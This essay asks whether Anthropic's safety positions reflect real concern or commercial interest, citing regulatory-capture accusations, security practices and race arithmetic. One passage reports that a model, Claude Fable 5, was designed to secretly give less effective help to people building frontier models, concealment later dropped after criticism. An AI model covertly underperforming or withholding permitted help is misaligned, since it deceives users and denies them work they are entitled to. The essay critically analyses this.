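In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Fortune (2025) reports. Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to benefit oneself at the expense of competitors. Strict rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Spending 50 million dollars on compliance would have taken 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that brought in 100 million dollars over the same period.

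Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai make a broader version of this argument. They describe Anthropic's work for the US military, its limits on military use and its policy proposals as parts of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. But the limits also drew Anthropic into a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Ben Thompson, a business analyst, offers a more persuasive account in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Stratechery, June 2026). He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they are unusually worried about superintelligence, and that this belief lets them justify one profitable decision after another. He calls the match between their principles and profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

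His best example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month. Anthropic had designed the model to give less effective help to people building frontier language models, without telling them when it did so. Anthropic explained in its published report on the model that it didn't want to accelerate developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It expected the measure to affect about three requests in 10,000. After criticism, Anthropic dropped the concealment and had Fable pass such requests to an older model, with a notice to the user.

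A lab would refuse to help its rivals whether it was worried about competition or model risk. Reece (2026) quotes Thompson, who as a business analyst saw an understandable decision to cut off would-be competitors, while Anthropic's employees and supporters saw a regrettable but necessary safety measure.

In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a way to tell the two apart. He argued that if the lab with the best model wants AI to slow down, it should stop using that model for frontier research itself and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and his proposal wouldn't reliably produce one, since another lab could use the model to build a better one. But he identifies a good test, which is whether a lab accepts the restriction it imposes on others. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced in November,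 partly passes this test.

A lab's choice between two safe options can also reveal its motives. When it released Fable, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, saying it needed the data to detect attempts to get around its safeguards. It promised not to train on the data, but Thompson points out that it could have guaranteed this by storing the data with another company and chose not to. When a safer option is available, choosing the one that leaves more room for profit is evidence of a commercial motive, even if the safety reason is true.

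### The argument that the concern is real

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's proposals would bring new accusations of using fear as marketing. Amodei answered in his September essay that the company had warned about risks "even when this gets us accused of hype" and had tried to put caution before speed. Any chief executive would say this, and outsiders cannot easily check his statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

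Amodei's positions on the law are more informative. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, he argues that a federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. A lab that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. But supporting a strict bill puts little burden on a lab until Congress passes it, so these positions are weaker evidence than the money and time a lab gives up.

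Some of Anthropic's defenders and critics have interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at an investment firm that he says has invested in it. Critics who dismiss safety warnings as marketing don't have to answer them, and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, observed that treating safety as a mere commercial tactic is convenient for people who want AI to develop faster.

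The best argument for sincerity is that protecting a dangerous model from thieves is itself a safety measure. A lab that cared only about model risk would still need guards, locked systems and a short list of people with access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring frontier developers to protect their whole development environment from threats inside and outside the company. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage. Stopping a spy protects both the company's investment and the public.

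Because of this overlap, a lab can also cite danger to justify secrecy that benefits it commercially. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment could serve both commercial and safety purposes. If a competitor catches up, Anthropic loses business and, by its own reasoning, the world becomes less safe.

How a lab treats its rivals' security can help distinguish concern about model risk from commercial motives. A company that cared only about profit would welcome leaks of its competitors' secrets. In 2023, Amodei advised other labs to adopt need-to-know rules. Giving that advice required little sacrifice from him, but competition alone doesn't explain it.

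Anthropic also tries to make safety profitable. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. If this works, a sincere lab's safety measures will often help its business, so a commercial benefit does not prove bad faith. The strategy also makes sincerity harder for outsiders to recognise, because they will find fewer measures that only a sincere lab would take.

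### When speed comes first

OpenAI tightened its security faster after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to OODA Loop, a person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". If concern about model risk were the reason, controls should tighten when the lab's own models become more dangerous. But OpenAI's tests the following month rated GPT-4.5 no higher than "medium" in any category, so the danger of its models doesn't explain the timing. Espionage explains part of the change, since US authorities had warned technology startups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data, but it was a rival's success that sped up the work.

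Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure". If he is right, neither foreign spies nor the misuse of stolen models worries them enough to slow down. DePue is one former researcher giving his opinion, though some other OpenAI staff shared it. He wrote this before OpenAI restricted work on Astra and before Anthropic's delay, and it fits the labs' behaviour up to the summer of 2026 better than their behaviour since.

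DePue wrote "can't" rather than "won't", and some people think a leader who fears AI may still decide to race. In an example from Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay, things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome.

His example assumes that Anthropic wins if it stays in the race. Suppose instead that it has a chance *q* of winning, and that its presence makes the others hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *d* percentage points. The chance of a good outcome is then 60 + 20*q* − *d* per cent if Anthropic races, and 60 per cent if it stops. Racing is better only if *d* is less than 20*q*, which is about 7 points if Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning.

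Nobody has measured *d*, and much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about its size. A leader who believes *d* is small can justify speed, secrecy and high spending as safety measures, so these practices are even weaker evidence of what that leader wants.

People who are equally worried about AI can also disagree about how much delay is enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei expects one or two extra years to help a great deal, so a six-week delay is a larger step by his estimate than by Lifland's. A lab that shared Lifland's view would have to stop developing more capable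 models now, and no frontier lab has done that.
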